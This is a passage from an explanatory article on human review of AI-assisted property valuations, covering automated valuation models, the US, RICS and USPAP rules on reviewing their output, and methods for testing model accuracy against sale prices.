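# Human review of AI-assisted valuations: testing the model, stating its uncertainty and measuring how far reviewers rely on it

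## What an AI-assisted valuation is and where people come into it

An AI-assisted valuation is an estimate of what something is worth that a computer program produces in whole or in part, but that a person or organisation is still responsible for. Most of the practice and most of the rules concern real estate. Renigier-Bilozor, Ache and colleagues, in *FIGuring the Future*, trace automation in property valuation back to the 1950s, with wider use from the 1980s. The program is usually an automated valuation model (AVM), which estimates a property's value from data without anyone's judgement on the individual case. An appraisal, which the British call a valuation, is an opinion of value for which a named professional is responsible. A reviewer checks, changes or accepts the model's estimate, and need not be a licensed appraiser.

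### Market value and sale prices

The model, the appraiser and the reviewer all estimate market value. The International Valuation Standards Council (IVSC) writes standards that valuers in many countries follow. Its *Standards glossary* defines market value as the estimated amount for which an asset should change hands on a given date between an unconnected willing buyer and willing seller, after proper marketing, with both sides informed, prudent and free of compulsion. American mortgage lending uses a similar definition. Fannie Mae, a company that buys home loans from lenders, defines market value as the "most probable price" in a competitive and open market in its *Definition of Market Value* (2014).

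Both definitions describe an imaginary sale. IVSC's *IVS effective 31 January 2025* (2024) explains the consequences phrase by phrase. The value is an estimate for a single date rather than an actual sale price. It excludes any increase in price due to unusual financing or a seller's concession, and any advantage available to only one particular buyer, such as a neighbour who wants the plot next door. The seller is hypothetical too, so the real owner's debts and deadlines do not affect the value.

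Nobody can observe such a sale, so the people who build and test models use real prices in its place. Acevedo Villena, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Property Tax*, a joint study by MIT researchers and the assessor's office of Cook County, Illinois (the county that contains Chicago), treat the verified sale price as a proxy for a market value that stays unobserved. The proxy is noisy. Two bidders may both fall for the same house, or a seller with a new job in another city may take the first offer. Write V for the market value, P for the price and E for the model's estimate. Then

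log(E/P) = log(E/V) − log(P/V)

The left side is the error a tester can compute. On the right, the first term is the model's real error and the second is the noise in the price. Nobody can separate the two using a single sale. If a house worth $300,000 sells for $315,000, a model that estimated exactly $300,000 will appear to have missed by almost 5%.

Researchers remove some of the noise by excluding doubtful sales. When Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) assembled 26 million American transactions for *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, they kept only sales between unconnected parties and dropped foreclosures. The cleaning can never be complete because, as IVSC concedes, it can be hard to verify that a sale was forced.

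Most properties have no recent sale price. Redfin's *Only 28 Out of Every 1,000 U.S. Homes Changed Hands This Year* (2025) covers the first nine months of 2025, when turnover was the lowest in at least 30 years. The other 972 homes in each thousand had no sale in those months to check a valuation against. Homes that sell may also differ from those that don't, so a model's accuracy on sold homes is only indirect evidence of its accuracy on the rest.

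### The tools

Developers build an AVM by fitting a rule that links the prices of past sales to characteristics of the properties, such as floor area, age and location. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *How Residential Property Is Valued* gives an invented example of a simple rule, in which each extra square foot adds $50, each year of age takes off $500 and a porch adds $5,000. The office's current, more complex model uses LightGBM, software that builds a long series of decision trees, fits each one to the errors left by the earlier trees, and adds up their outputs. According to Acevedo Villena and colleagues, the model predicts the logarithm of the price and is fitted by minimising the average squared difference between predicted and actual logarithms. Using logarithms makes errors proportional, so a 10% miss on a bungalow counts as much as a 10% miss on a mansion.

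Mass appraisal applies the same idea to every property in a tax district at once. Renigier-Bilozor and colleagues distinguish AVMs, which banks use for individual properties when they approve or refinance a mortgage, from computer-assisted mass appraisal, which local governments use to assess property tax. Both can use the same statistics. Cook County has nearly 1.8 million parcels, and the assessor's staff test hundreds of candidate models against sale prices before they apply the best one to all homes in an area, sold or unsold. Many tax offices use simpler methods. Smith and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which only 16% of assessors' offices used AVMs. The others relied on tables that price each attribute, on similar sales picked by hand, or on other methods. Smith and colleagues warn that the survey was not representative, and it is now seven years old.

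Models of both kinds have tended to lack facts that any visitor would notice, such as a new kitchen or a rotten porch. Until October 2026, Clear Capital's lending AVM treated every house as average in condition, which risked overvaluing run-down houses and undervaluing renovated ones (Clear Capital, 2026). The company now adds condition and quality scores that software computes from photographs. It reports that 3.81% more valuations fall within 10% of market value as a result, which is a modest gain given how important this information seems.

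Software can rate the condition of a house's exterior about as well as one person can. Yao, Ghorbany and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multimodal LLMs for Built Environment and Housing Attribute Assessment*, had seven people rate 1,281 street photographs on a five-point scale from uninhabitable to excellent. On average, one person's ratings correlated at 0.78 with the mean rating of the other six. Gemma 3 27B, an openly available language model that accepts images, reached 0.77 against the mean of all seven with written instructions alone, and up to 0.83 after training on some of the photographs. But a street photograph doesn't show the interior, and raters who agree about paintwork may still misjudge what buyers will pay for it. Hossain, Das and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Multimodal House Price Prediction using Structured, Textual, and Visual Features*, predict prices directly.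 They use one language model to extract facts from listing text, such as the distance to the town centre, and a second model to sort the listing's photographs into indoor, outdoor, mixed and floorplan groups. An ordinary price model given all of this information predicts better than models without it.

Appraisers also use language models themselves. Graham and Xiong (2026), in *A New Frontier of Valuation*, a study of commercial property, call this "valuation automation", where software takes over single tasks within the old method, such as drafting the description of a building for the report. They reserve "automated valuation" for a model that replaces the method and produces the figure itself. In Peck's *Artificial Intelligence* article on American appraisers, the head of an appraisal software company describes a program that automates a single task. It reads a sales contract, extracts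 the price, date and any concessions, and highlights where each one came from. He says this cuts ten or twelve minutes of work to five seconds. He also insists that the appraiser check every item against the highlighted text, because language models sometimes generate convincing but false details, and an appraiser could lose their licence over a comparable sale that never happened.

A comparable is a recent sale of a similar property, and an adjustment is the amount an appraiser adds to or subtracts from its price for each difference from the property being valued. A language model can propose adjustments one by one or estimate a price directly from the comparables. Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025), in *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, tested the direct method on data from four countries, giving three models up to ten similar or nearby properties with their prices.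 The models came close to a standard LightGBM model but did not beat it, and their price ranges were too narrow. All three were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do. Meanwhile, agents interviewed in RISMedia's *How Brokers Are Pivoting Pricing Conversations Amid Rise in AI-Driven Valuations* (2026) describe talking with more and more clients who bring an estimate from the listings site Zillow, or from ChatGPT or Claude.

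### From full appraisal to no review

The same tool can be used in processes that range from one in which an appraiser does nearly everything to one in which no person reviews the valuation. In what Fannie Mae calls a traditional appraisal, the appraiser inspects the inside and outside of the property in person and uses software only for parts of the work. This inspection gives the appraiser a fair chance of noticing a wrong fact in the records.

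In a desktop or hybrid appraisal, the appraiser does not visit the property. The appraiser still forms the opinion of value and carries the legal duties that come with signing it, but works from records or, in a hybrid, from data that someone else has collected on site. Fannie Mae allows that person to be a trained estate agent or insurance inspector. Lenders disagree about whether hybrids are good enough. Fannie Mae and its counterpart Freddie Mac widened eligibility for them in 2025, but U.S. Bank's *Acceptability of Hybrid Appraisals* (2026) rules them out for loans submitted to the bank, even though the bank accepts full appraisals and, in some cases, waivers with no appraisal at all.

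With more automation, a model values everything and people look closely only at the cases that stand out. The rule for choosing which valuations go to a person is called routing. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Desk Review* describes one such procedure in detail. After the model has run, analysts compare each estimate with any recent sale price, the previous year's value and the values of similar homes nearby. If something looks unusual, they examine the deed, aerial and other pictures of the building, and the office's older records.

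The analyst then has limited options. If the recorded characteristics are wrong, for example because a storey is missing, the value may change, but a senior data scientist calculates the new figure by running the corrected facts through the model. A fault in the software's output or the authority of a senior official can also justify an override, which is a decision to replace or change the model's estimate. An odd ratio between estimate and sale price is not enough on its own, which is sensible because the price may be the figure that is out of line. Every change needs a recorded comment. The weakness of any such arrangement is that it can miss errors that produce ordinary-looking values. If the records omit an extension but the value still resembles those of neighbouring properties, nothing prompts anyone to open the file.

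A dip sample, a random selection of finished valuations that someone checks for quality, can include those cases. Because the selection is random, its error rate estimates the error rate of the whole batch, including valuations that nobody thought suspicious. But the sample does little for the owner of a badly valued house outside it. An office that checks 2% of its valuations will leave about 98% of its individual mistakes uncorrected unless it finds and fixes a common cause.

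Finally, some valuations get no human review unless somebody objects. Under one option, "value acceptance", Fannie Mae uses data and a model to confirm the price, without an appraiser. BAM's *Fannie Mae Announces Alternatives to the Traditional Appraisal* reports the company's view that this fits best in low-risk refinancing with plenty of data. Property tax relies on objections on a large scale, even in places like Cook County, where analysts have already reviewed the model's output. The Cook County Board of Review's *Annual Report* (2026) counts 578,057 parcels decided on appeal for tax year 2024, close to a third of the county's total.

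Appeals may correct little. GlobeSt's *Cook County Wrestles Over CRE Property Valuations* (2025), a trade-press article about commercial property, covers a study, commissioned by the county board president's office, that found appeals did not improve accuracy. One reason to expect this is that an owner whose building is assessed 20% too low has no motive to appeal, so complaints come only from owners who think their assessment is too high.

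### Who pays for an error

In lending, a valuation that is too high leaves the lender with less security than it thinks. If the borrower stops paying and the house sells for less than the debt, the lender, or an investor who has since bought the loan, bears the loss. The borrower may also have paid too much for the house and be unable to clear the debt by selling it. A valuation that is too low mainly hurts the borrower, who gets a smaller loan or a worse rate, or loses the purchase, while the lender only misses some sound business.

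These interests also influence human valuers. In an older interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the real estate professor Benjamin Keys said that appraisers were under heavy pressure to hit particular prices during the housing boom, and that those who resisted risked losing the next job. An appraiser's valuation is therefore not a neutral benchmark for judging a model's.

An owner whose home is overvalued pays too much property tax, and other owners pay less, because the levy raises a fixed total. Smith and colleagues show that in a simple system without exemptions, a percentage error in the value becomes the same percentage error in the tax rate. If a $200,000 house is assessed at $240,000, its owner pays 20% too much. American assessors on average overvalue cheap homes and undervalue expensive ones, largely because they work from sparse data. A model with few facts about each house gives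 estimates that are pulled toward the local average, which is too high for the cheapest houses and too low for the most expensive.

The decision is high-stakes because the sums are large for a household, the person who bears the loss has seldom chosen the model or seen how it works, and a mistake may never come to light if the property does not sell. A serious error is an estimate far enough from the true value to change the decision, taken here as 20%.

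Valuers meet similar problems outside real estate. A stake in a private company has no quoted price, and the parties may want a figure that is fair to both of them, which IVSC treats as a separate basis called equitable value. A painting can go decades between auctions. Insurance claims often require an estimate of the cost of repair, which can't be checked against a sale price.

### A running example

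An invented mortgage application serves as a numerical example throughout. A borrower wants a $320,000 loan against a house. The AVM's estimate of the house's value is $400,000, while an appraiser working without the model values it at $440,000. The valuation after review is $410,000.

The loan is 80% of the model's figure, about 73% of the appraiser's and 78% of the reviewed one. If the lender's limit is 80%, the loan is within it on all three figures, but exactly at the limit on the model's. If the house is really worth $333,000, the model's estimate is 20% too high and the loan is 96% of the value. The costs of a forced sale could easily exceed the remaining $13,000. If the house is really worth $500,000, the model's estimate is 20% too low, and a lender relying on it would refuse a borrower who needed more than $320,000, although the same limit applied to the true value would allow up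 to $400,000.

The reviewed figure is $10,000 from the model's and $30,000 from the appraiser's. These figures alone don't show whether there was a good reason for that, such as a comparable sale that the appraiser had missed, or whether seeing the model's figure shifted the judgement toward it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

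## What the rules require of the person who reviews and signs

Someone must take responsibility for the $410,000 valuation in the running example. Their profession and the lender's use of the model determine what they must do and write down. American lenders must follow a federal rule on the quality of AVMs. Chartered surveyors in any country must follow a professional standard on artificial intelligence (AI). American appraisers work to general professional standards, and since April 2026 they have had new advice on how these apply to software.

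### The American rule on AVMs

Six federal agencies, including the main bank regulators, explain the rule in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). It took effect on 1 October 2025. It binds mortgage lenders, and the companies that turn home loans into securities for investors, when they use an AVM to determine what a borrower's main home is worth as security for a loan. These institutions must adopt policies, procedures and control systems designed to

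- ensure a high level of confidence in the AVM's estimates
- guard against tampering with the data
- try to prevent conflicts of interest
- make tests and reviews of random samples compulsory
- comply with laws against discrimination.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, set the first four aims. The agencies added the fifth, on discrimination, and some commenters worried about how lenders would implement it. The agencies replied that lenders already had to obey anti-discrimination laws and could choose an approach that suited their business.

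Only the aim on sample testing comes close to requiring human review. But a lender could probably do much of that testing by comparing a sample of AVM estimates with later sale prices, which doesn't require anyone to judge a particular house.

The rule covers new loans, but it also applies when a lender uses an AVM to decide whether to change the terms of an existing mortgage, or to cut or freeze a home equity line of credit, which lets an owner borrow against the house as needed. Two commenters feared that this would raise costs for borrowers already in difficulty. The agencies kept these decisions in the rule because lenders often use AVMs for them and many already had controls they could extend.

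Whether the rule covers the $400,000 estimate in the running example depends on how the lender uses it. The rule applies if a loan officer uses the estimate to prepare an evaluation, a simpler kind of valuation that regulators accept instead of an appraisal for some loans. One reason is that the person who prepares an evaluation doesn't need an appraiser's licence. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed appraiser consults the estimate while preparing an appraisal, because the appraiser must meet separate professional standards. It also doesn't apply if the lender obtains the $440,000 appraisal first and runs the AVM only to check it.

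The agencies exempted such checks because the appraisal determines the value and the check is a separate control. This is a weak reason for leaving the model untested, since an inaccurate AVM will raise false alarms about good appraisals and miss bad ones. Some commenters wanted these uses covered, in part so that lenders would identify discriminatory appraisals.

When Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac waives an appraisal, that company, not the lender, must control the quality of the AVM behind the decision. Commenters had pointed out that lenders could hardly test these models, because the two companies don't share their data and test results. But a lender that buys a commercial AVM remains responsible for the model, though it may hire an outside firm to help test it.

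The rule sets no maximum error, minimum sample size or qualification for reviewers. Each institution designs its own controls to suit its size, complexity and risks. Most commenters supported this approach, arguing that detailed requirements would burden small lenders and soon go out of date. A minority replied that small banks might prefer clear instructions, and that borrowers deserve the same protection whether their lender is small or large. Two commenters proposed requiring some standard tests and reports and leaving the rest to each institution. The agencies' worry about changing technology is a weaker objection to that proposal, because anyone can compute the share of estimates that fall within 10% of the sale price, whatever kind of model produced them.

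Lenders have the same freedom over records. Their own policies and their regulator's guidance largely determine what they keep on file about a single valuation. The agencies considered turning their more detailed 2010 guidance on AVMs into binding rules but decided against it. A separate regulation generally requires lenders to give applicants for a first mortgage a copy of any written valuation, including one from an AVM, but not an explanation of the model's methods. The borrower in the example could therefore see the $400,000 figure without learning why it was $40,000 below the appraiser's.

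### The RICS standard for surveyors

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) is a professional body whose members value and manage property in many countries. Its standard *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out duties that its members and regulated firms have had since 9 March 2026. RICS considers the standard in disciplinary cases and thinks courts are likely to do the same.

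The duties apply to AI output that has a material impact on a surveying service. The surveyor judges this by considering whether the output could influence the service and, if so, what kind of influence it has. Examples of output with a material impact include a document summary that the surveyor relies on in a report, text that makes up a significant part of an opinion, and a recommendation about which part of a building to check for a fault. An AVM estimate used as the starting point for a valuation would surely qualify.

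The standard requires a surveyor or firm to record a finding of material impact and the reasons for it, but not a finding of no material impact. A firm could therefore wrongly decide that its software is only a convenience and leave no record of that decision for anyone to question later.

For output that does matter, the surveyor must use professional judgement to decide how reliable it is. RICS defines this judgement as a combination of knowledge, skills, experience and professional scepticism. The surveyor must put the decision in writing, with five contents:

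- any relevant assumptions
- the main concerns about reliability, including the reliability of the underlying data
- the reason for each concern
- whether anything could reduce it
- its effect on the overall reliability of the output, with a conclusion on whether the output is reasonable to use for its intended purpose.

In the running example, a surveyor might write that the $400,000 estimate assumes a house in average condition, but that photographs show a new kitchen and bathroom missing from the model's data. An inspection could establish the house's actual condition. Without one, the surveyor might conclude that the estimate is reasonable as a rough check on the valuation but not as its basis.

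A named, qualified surveyor must write this decision or supervise whoever does, and must accept responsibility for the use of the output. This prevents a firm from blaming "the system" for a bad valuation. If the decision is that the output isn't fit for its purpose, the surveyor or firm must tell the client in writing and explain why.

Pullinger and Rowlands relax the requirement for automated or high-volume work, where they consider it generally disproportionate to scrutinise every output. Firms must instead take random dip samples at regular intervals, and they remain accountable for every output, including those they didn't check. The standard doesn't specify the sample size, who should check the sampled valuations, or whether the checker should form an opinion before seeing the model's valuation. A homeowner whose valuation came from a large automated batch is therefore unlikely to have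 a surveyor's written decision about that house, although the same firm might have to write one for a single valuation done with similar software.

Firms have further duties before anyone uses the software. They must assess in writing whether AI is the most appropriate tool for the task, and keep a register of each system, its purpose, and its dates of first use and next review. They must also keep a register of risks, such as bias and wrong output, and update it at least every quarter. When they buy from a supplier, they must ask in writing about matters such as the accuracy of the training data and any gaps in it. If the supplier reveals little, the firm must record the missing information as a risk, but it may still buy the product.

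The firm must tell clients in writing, in advance, when and why it will use AI. The contract must explain how a client can contest the use of AI, seek redress and, if the firm allows it, opt out. The firm must also provide its decisions about reliability on request. This is more than an American appraiser's client can expect. But in mortgage work the client is usually the lender, so the notice may never reach the homebuyer.

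### Advisory Opinion 41 for American appraisers

American appraisers follow the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP) when a law, a regulation or an agreement with the client requires it. The Appraisal Standards Board, part of the non-profit Appraisal Foundation, writes these standards. It also issues advisory opinions, which illustrate how the existing duties apply but create no new ones.

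Advisory Opinion 41 covers the use of technology in appraisals and appraisal reviews. A Foundation newsletter, included in the May meeting papers of the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board (2026), gives 16 April 2026 as the adoption date. That date may be wrong, because the Standards Board had planned to hear spoken comments at a public meeting a week later. The details below come from the second draft, dated 12 March 2026, which the Nebraska Real Property Appraiser Board (2026) reprinted in its papers for an earlier meeting. The Standards Board may have changed the wording before adoption.

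The draft begins by distinguishing a tool's output from "assignment results", the USPAP term for the appraiser's own opinions and conclusions. Output is only information until an appraiser has evaluated it and decided whether and how to use it. One of the draft's examples is a capitalisation rate, the ratio of yearly income to price that appraisers use to value rented buildings. Whether the rate comes from a generative AI tool or a data company's published tables, the appraiser did not develop it and has to evaluate it before relying on it.

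The draft suggests four ways to do this. The appraiser can assess whether the tool suits the job, and get training if necessary. They can consider whether its data and assumptions are relevant. Where necessary, they can repeat the analysis by a method they understand and control. They can also determine whether the output is credible enough for its intended use. For the house in the running example, repeating the analysis would mean working out a value from comparable sales. Repeating the analysis is the most demanding of the four checks, and the draft lets the appraiser decide when it is necessary.

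#### How well an appraiser must understand the tool

The first draft required appraisers to "understand" their tools, and this passage drew more comments than any other. Commenters feared that it would require an engineer's knowledge, which few appraisers have and which makers of commercial software seldom let them acquire. The National Association of Realtors (NAR), which represents estate agents, also found some of the first draft's language potentially confusing. NAR (2026) reports that its letter on the second draft praised the added clarity.

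In response, the Standards Board explained that appraisers need to know what a tool is for, recognise its limits, understand in functional terms how it processes information, and evaluate whether its output is credible for the job. They don't need to be able to design or build it. For regression, a standard statistical method for relating prices to property characteristics, they need to be able to tell a strong relationship from a weak one, but not to reproduce the calculation.

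This is a sensible answer to the complaint, but hidden software errors are a harder problem. An appraiser who knows that an AVM treats every house as average in condition can allow for it, but has little chance of finding a programming mistake in the vendor's software. The draft directly addresses such mistakes by letting appraisers use a tool whose errors they might be unable to detect, while holding them responsible for any conclusion they base on it. This gives the client somebody to hold to account but does not make the mistakes easier to find.

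The agencies behind the AVM rule set a stricter duty than the draft opinion, which allows an appraiser to rely on output after evaluating it. The agencies exempted appraisers because, in their view, an appraiser must reach a conclusion that can be supported independently and must not rely on an AVM to determine the value. The two positions are compatible if the appraiser treats the AVM as one piece of evidence among several, but they conflict if the appraiser adopts the $400,000 figure after checking only that the model seems sound.

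#### Records and disclosure

USPAP requires appraisers to keep a workfile, a record of the evidence and reasoning behind each assignment. Under the draft, an appraiser who relied on a tool's output must show in the file how that output contributed to the conclusions. The file may need to contain the output, the data behind it and any prompts the appraiser typed. An appraiser who tested the tool on an earlier job can cite that test only if it fits the new property and purpose.

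The duty is looser when an appraiser looked at output but didn't use it. The required contents of the file then depend on what clients would expect and what other appraisers would do in a similar assignment. If reviewing the output was an expected part of the work, the file may need notes or a short explanation of why the appraiser didn't use it. An appraiser who saw the $400,000 estimate, rejected it and settled on $410,000 might have to explain the rejection. But if consulting an AVM wasn't expected, the file might never mention the estimate, even though seeing it could have influenced the final figure.

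Appraisers don't have to name a tool in the report merely because they used it. They must disclose it when leaving it out would make the report misleading, and they may need to disclose it when they relied on output from a process they couldn't fully see. An appraiser who enters the data and writes the formulas in a spreadsheet, or who uses an AI assistant to look for arithmetic errors, can explain the analysis without naming the tool. Appraisers don't need to disclose or keep a record of software that corrects grammar.

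#### The opinions it replaced

In *Why Advisory Opinion 41 Matters to Real Estate Appraisers*, Hogan (2026) writes that the Standards Board retired two older opinions when it adopted the new one. These were Advisory Opinion 18, from 1998, on AVMs, and Advisory Opinion 37, from 2018, on regression and similar tools. Hogan, who is chief appraiser at the valuation company Valligent, welcomes the change.

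Advisory Opinion 18 was more specific in some respects. It listed five questions that an appraiser should be able to answer yes to before using an AVM, including whether the output was credible and whether it was reliable enough for the assignment. It also advised appraisers to state the AVM's name and version in the report and briefly describe its methods. The new draft makes these details optional in most cases, so readers of an appraisal may learn less about the software used.

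Some of the old examples are still useful. In one, an appraiser has found an AVM reliable enough for home equity loans, where the lender looks mainly at the borrower's ability to pay. A different client then wants the appraiser to use it alone to value an identical house for an employee's relocation. This client needs a more reliable figure because a sale is imminent, so the appraiser has to decide again whether the AVM is good enough. Advisory Opinion 37 describes an appraiser who doesn't know what a standard deviation is, assumes that a large one must be good, and accepts the software's adjustment for a swimming pool. That appraiser has broken USPAP's rule on competence.

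Client demands can make these duties expensive to follow, since an appraiser may lose the fee to a competitor who asks fewer questions. In another example in Advisory Opinion 18, a client asks an appraiser to save money by basing the valuation on the results of a "Blue Box AVM", whose developer thinks appraisers don't need to know how it works. The appraiser must still learn how it works or, if that is impossible, discuss the problem with the client and perhaps decline the job. The new draft takes the same position on tools that a client requires.

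### European law and the American executive order

Pullinger and Rowlands cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of legislation that surveyors must also obey, and that overrides the RICS standard where the two conflict. Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output.

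The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness but not valuing property. A system that only estimates what a house would sell for therefore appears to fall outside Article 14. A system that combined that estimate with the applicant's income and debts to assess creditworthiness would probably fall within it. The duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so lenders need to check the current date.

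*Promoting Access to Mortgage Credit* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 13 March 2026, directs US financial regulators to "consider" wider use of AI valuation tools and of desktop and hybrid appraisals. They are also to consider simpler qualifications for appraisers and lighter appraisal requirements for low-risk loans. The order did not change the AVM rule or the appraisal regulations. The Appraisal Institute (2026), a professional association, welcomed the order's focus on access to credit and said that appraisers were already bringing AI into their work.

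If regulators act on these suggestions, more loans could go ahead without an appraisal. The duty to review would then shift from an appraiser who signs for one house to a lender that must maintain adequate policies for all the houses. The order also asks regulators to consider moving their inspections of mortgage lending away from process and technical compliance. The AVM rule is mostly about process, so this change could weaken its enforcement even if its text stayed the same.

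### Whether review catches errors

None of these regimes requires an institution to find out how often its reviewers catch serious errors. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 AVM estimates, of which 50 are wrong by 20% or more, and correct ten of those 50. The files on the other 40 could each contain a list of assumptions, a plausible reason for accepting the estimate and a signature, so an inspector who read only the files might find nothing wrong.

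Most of the testing the rules mention is of software. The AVM rule requires sample testing to support confidence in the models. RICS requires firms that buy AI systems to record how far they or others have tested those systems in practice, but it sets no minimum, so a firm could truthfully record hardly any testing. Dip samples come closest to measuring human review, because they can find errors that a reviewer missed. But RICS doesn't ask firms to calculate how many errors reviewers missed, and a checker who sees the model's figure first may miss the same errors.

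When a client asks an appraiser only whether an AVM's estimate is credible for a particular house, the appraiser is providing a professional service for which USPAP has no specific performance standards, according to Advisory Opinion 18. The general rules on ethics and competence still apply. This is the oldest gap in the rules, and it concerns the work most like reviewing an AVM. Retiring the opinion doesn't fill the gap, because advisory opinions can't create standards.

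Sales are infrequent and prices are noisy, so it would be unfair to discipline an appraiser over one bad result. That is a reason to judge individual professionals by their conduct, but a lender can still measure results across hundreds of cases.

The rules also don't require reviewers to write down their own figure before they see the model's. Without that figure, the file can't show whether a model's estimate of $400,000 anchored a reviewer who settled on $410,000. The reviewer might have been ready to accept $440,000, then seen the estimate and looked for a comparable sale to justify going lower. The file would contain the same sale and explanation if the reviewer had found the sale before seeing the estimate.

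## Testing the model against sale prices

The federal AVM rule requires American lenders to test random samples of estimates but lets them choose the method. Several commenters asked the agencies to work with the industry on a body to set standards for AVMs and an independent one to test them. According to the Federal Register, the agencies thought such bodies could help but did not require lenders to use them. Lenders and vendors therefore design their own tests, and a model that looks excellent in one can look mediocre in another.

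### The order of a fair test

The tester needs an estimate that nobody could have adjusted to fit the price. This takes four steps:

1. Freeze the model. The tester records its version, data and settings, and nobody changes them until the test ends.
2. Value a large random sample of properties before anyone knows their sale or asking prices, and store the dated estimates where the vendor can't alter them.
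3. Wait for some of the properties to sell.
4. Compare each stored estimate with the price, excluding doubtful sales by rules written in advance.

The main drawback of this test is the wait for homes to sell. At the turnover rate Redfin reported for 2025, a tester who stored 100,000 estimates would have about 2,800 sale prices to compare after nine months. Prices may also change in that time. If they rise by 3% between the valuation and the sale, an estimate that was exactly right when it was made will look about 3% too low. The tester can correct for this with a local price index or count only sales in the first few months, but should choose one method before seeing the results.

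The rules for excluding sales need the same discipline. The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) writes standards for tax offices. The 2013 version of its *Standard on Ratio Studies* lists several causes of an extreme ratio between estimate and price. Some are faults in the sale data, such as a mistyped price or a sale outside the open market, and others are faults in the estimate. A tester who deletes extreme ratios without checking their cause may delete the serious errors the test is meant to find.

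The stored estimates should also stay private. *Online Property Valuation, Price Discovery, and Market Efficiency in the Housing Market* examines the Zestimate, Zillow's published estimate of a home's value. Sellers whose Zestimate was too high asked for more, and those who sold eventually got more than sellers of similar homes whose Zestimate was too low. Publishing an estimate can thus move the sale price closer to it, and a test against that price would then overstate the model's accuracy.

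### Shortcuts that make a model look better

The most common shortcut is to test the model after a home has gone on the market. Clear Capital's *A Lender's Guide to the Top 3 AVM Testing Methods* warns that most AVMs have access to asking prices, which agents enter in a shared database, and can easily use them to predict the price the buyer has agreed to pay. Suppose a model values a house at $400,000 before the owner lists it for $430,000. The model then raises its estimate to $428,000, and the house sells for $425,000. The first estimate is off by about 6% and the second by less than 1%, mostly because the model used the asking price.

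When an owner refinances a mortgage, the house isn't for sale, so the model has no asking price to copy. A purchase usually has an asking price, but the lender wants an opinion independent of the buyer's and seller's. HouseCanary, a company that sells AVMs, proposes that at least 80% of estimates should fall within 10% of the sale price in a test on purchases, but only 60% in a test before listing. These are proposed pass marks rather than results, but the gap between them suggests that asking prices make the estimates much more accurate.

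Testing the model against appraisals doesn't solve the problem. When a home is being bought, appraisers usually value it at or above the contract price (Krivorotov and Lacour-Little, 2020, *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*).

Developers often take a different shortcut and split the sales at random. They might train the model on 80% of the sales from 2025 and test it on the rest. When the model values a house that sold in June, it may already have trained on the July sale of the house next door. It has also seen the price level in every month of the test. In real use it has neither advantage, so the developer should train it on sales up to a certain date and test it only on later ones. Vendors can truthfully describe both designs as "out-of-sample", which means only that the model did not train on the test sales.

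Even a well-timed test covers only homes that sell. According to the Zestimate paper, sellers with overvalued homes are more likely to withdraw them from the market, so the test misses some overvaluations.

Tax offices can make this problem worse through "sales chasing", which means revaluing sold homes to match their prices while leaving the others alone. The office then appears accurate, although its values for unsold homes may be poor. Where sales chasing is confirmed, IAAO's (2026) summary of proposed changes to the standard recommends repeating the test with a sample period that rules it out, such as one after the valuation date. Freezing the model follows the same principle. An auditor can also check whether an office has treated sold and unsold homes alike, as San Matteo Data Analytics' *2025 Property Assessment Study Yuma County* (2025) did in Colorado.

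Neither method covers the homes that owners withdrew from the market. To include them, a tester could pay for independent appraisals of a random sample of unsold homes. These appraisals would also contain errors, but the appraisers would have no contract price to follow.

Finally, a model may return no valuation for a property, usually because it has too little data. Suppose a lender submits 1,000 homes to two models. Model A values 950 and gets 80% of those within 10% of the sale price, which is 760 homes. Model B values 700 and gets 88% within 10%, which is 616 homes. Model B's higher percentage may be partly due to leaving out the difficult homes. To compare the models fairly, the tester should score them on the homes that both valued and report how many each left unvalued. Model B might still be the better choice for a lender that can afford appraisals of the other 300.

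### Measuring the errors

Five invented sales show how the usual measures work. For each sale, the ratio is the estimate divided by the price, and the error is the ratio minus one.

| Price ($000) | Estimate ($000) | Ratio | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 210 | 1.05 | +5% |
| 250 | 245 | 0.98 | −2% |
| 300 | 315 | 1.05 | +5% |
| 400 | 380 | 0.95 | −5% |
| 500 | 450 | 0.90 | −10% |

Write E for an estimate, P for a price, r for the ratio E/P, e for the error and n for the number of sales. The first five measures are common in lending:

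| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median absolute percentage error | middle value of the errors, ignoring their signs | 5% |
| Share within 10% | sales with e from −10% to +10%, divided by n | 100% |
| Hit rate | properties valued, divided by properties submitted | depends on how many the model declined |
| Forecast standard deviation | √[sum of (e − mean e)² / (n − 1)] | 6.5% |
| Share overvalued by more than 20% | sales with r above 1.20, divided by n | 0% |

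The median error of 5% is easy to understand. It means that half the errors are no larger than 5%, but it doesn't measure how large the others are. If the model had valued the last home at $900,000 instead of $450,000, the median would still be 5%.

The share within 10% would fall to 80% in that case. But a home overvalued by 11% counts the same as one overvalued by 80%, and small changes near the limit can affect the share. The last home in the table is undervalued by exactly 10%, so an estimate one dollar lower would also reduce the share to 80%.

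The forecast standard deviation measures how widely the errors spread around their average. The formula squares each difference, so large errors count heavily. The $900,000 estimate would raise the result from 6.5% to about 36%. The formula also subtracts the average error, so a model that overvalued every home by 15% would have a forecast standard deviation of zero. The tester should therefore also report the average error, which is −1.4% here. Vendors often supply a forecast standard deviation with each estimate as a guide to its likely range.

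None of the five homes is overvalued by more than 20%, but five sales can't show that such errors are rare. Even if a tester found none in 100 randomly chosen sales, the true share could plausibly be as high as 3%. Measuring how often serious errors occur requires many more sales than estimating the median error.

### Ratio studies

Tax offices test their values with a ratio study, which uses the same ratios mainly to check whether the office has treated owners alike. The median ratio measures the overall level of the values. In the example it is 0.98, which is within the IAAO's accepted range of 0.90 to 1.10.

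The coefficient of dispersion (COD) measures how far the ratios typically lie from the median ratio:

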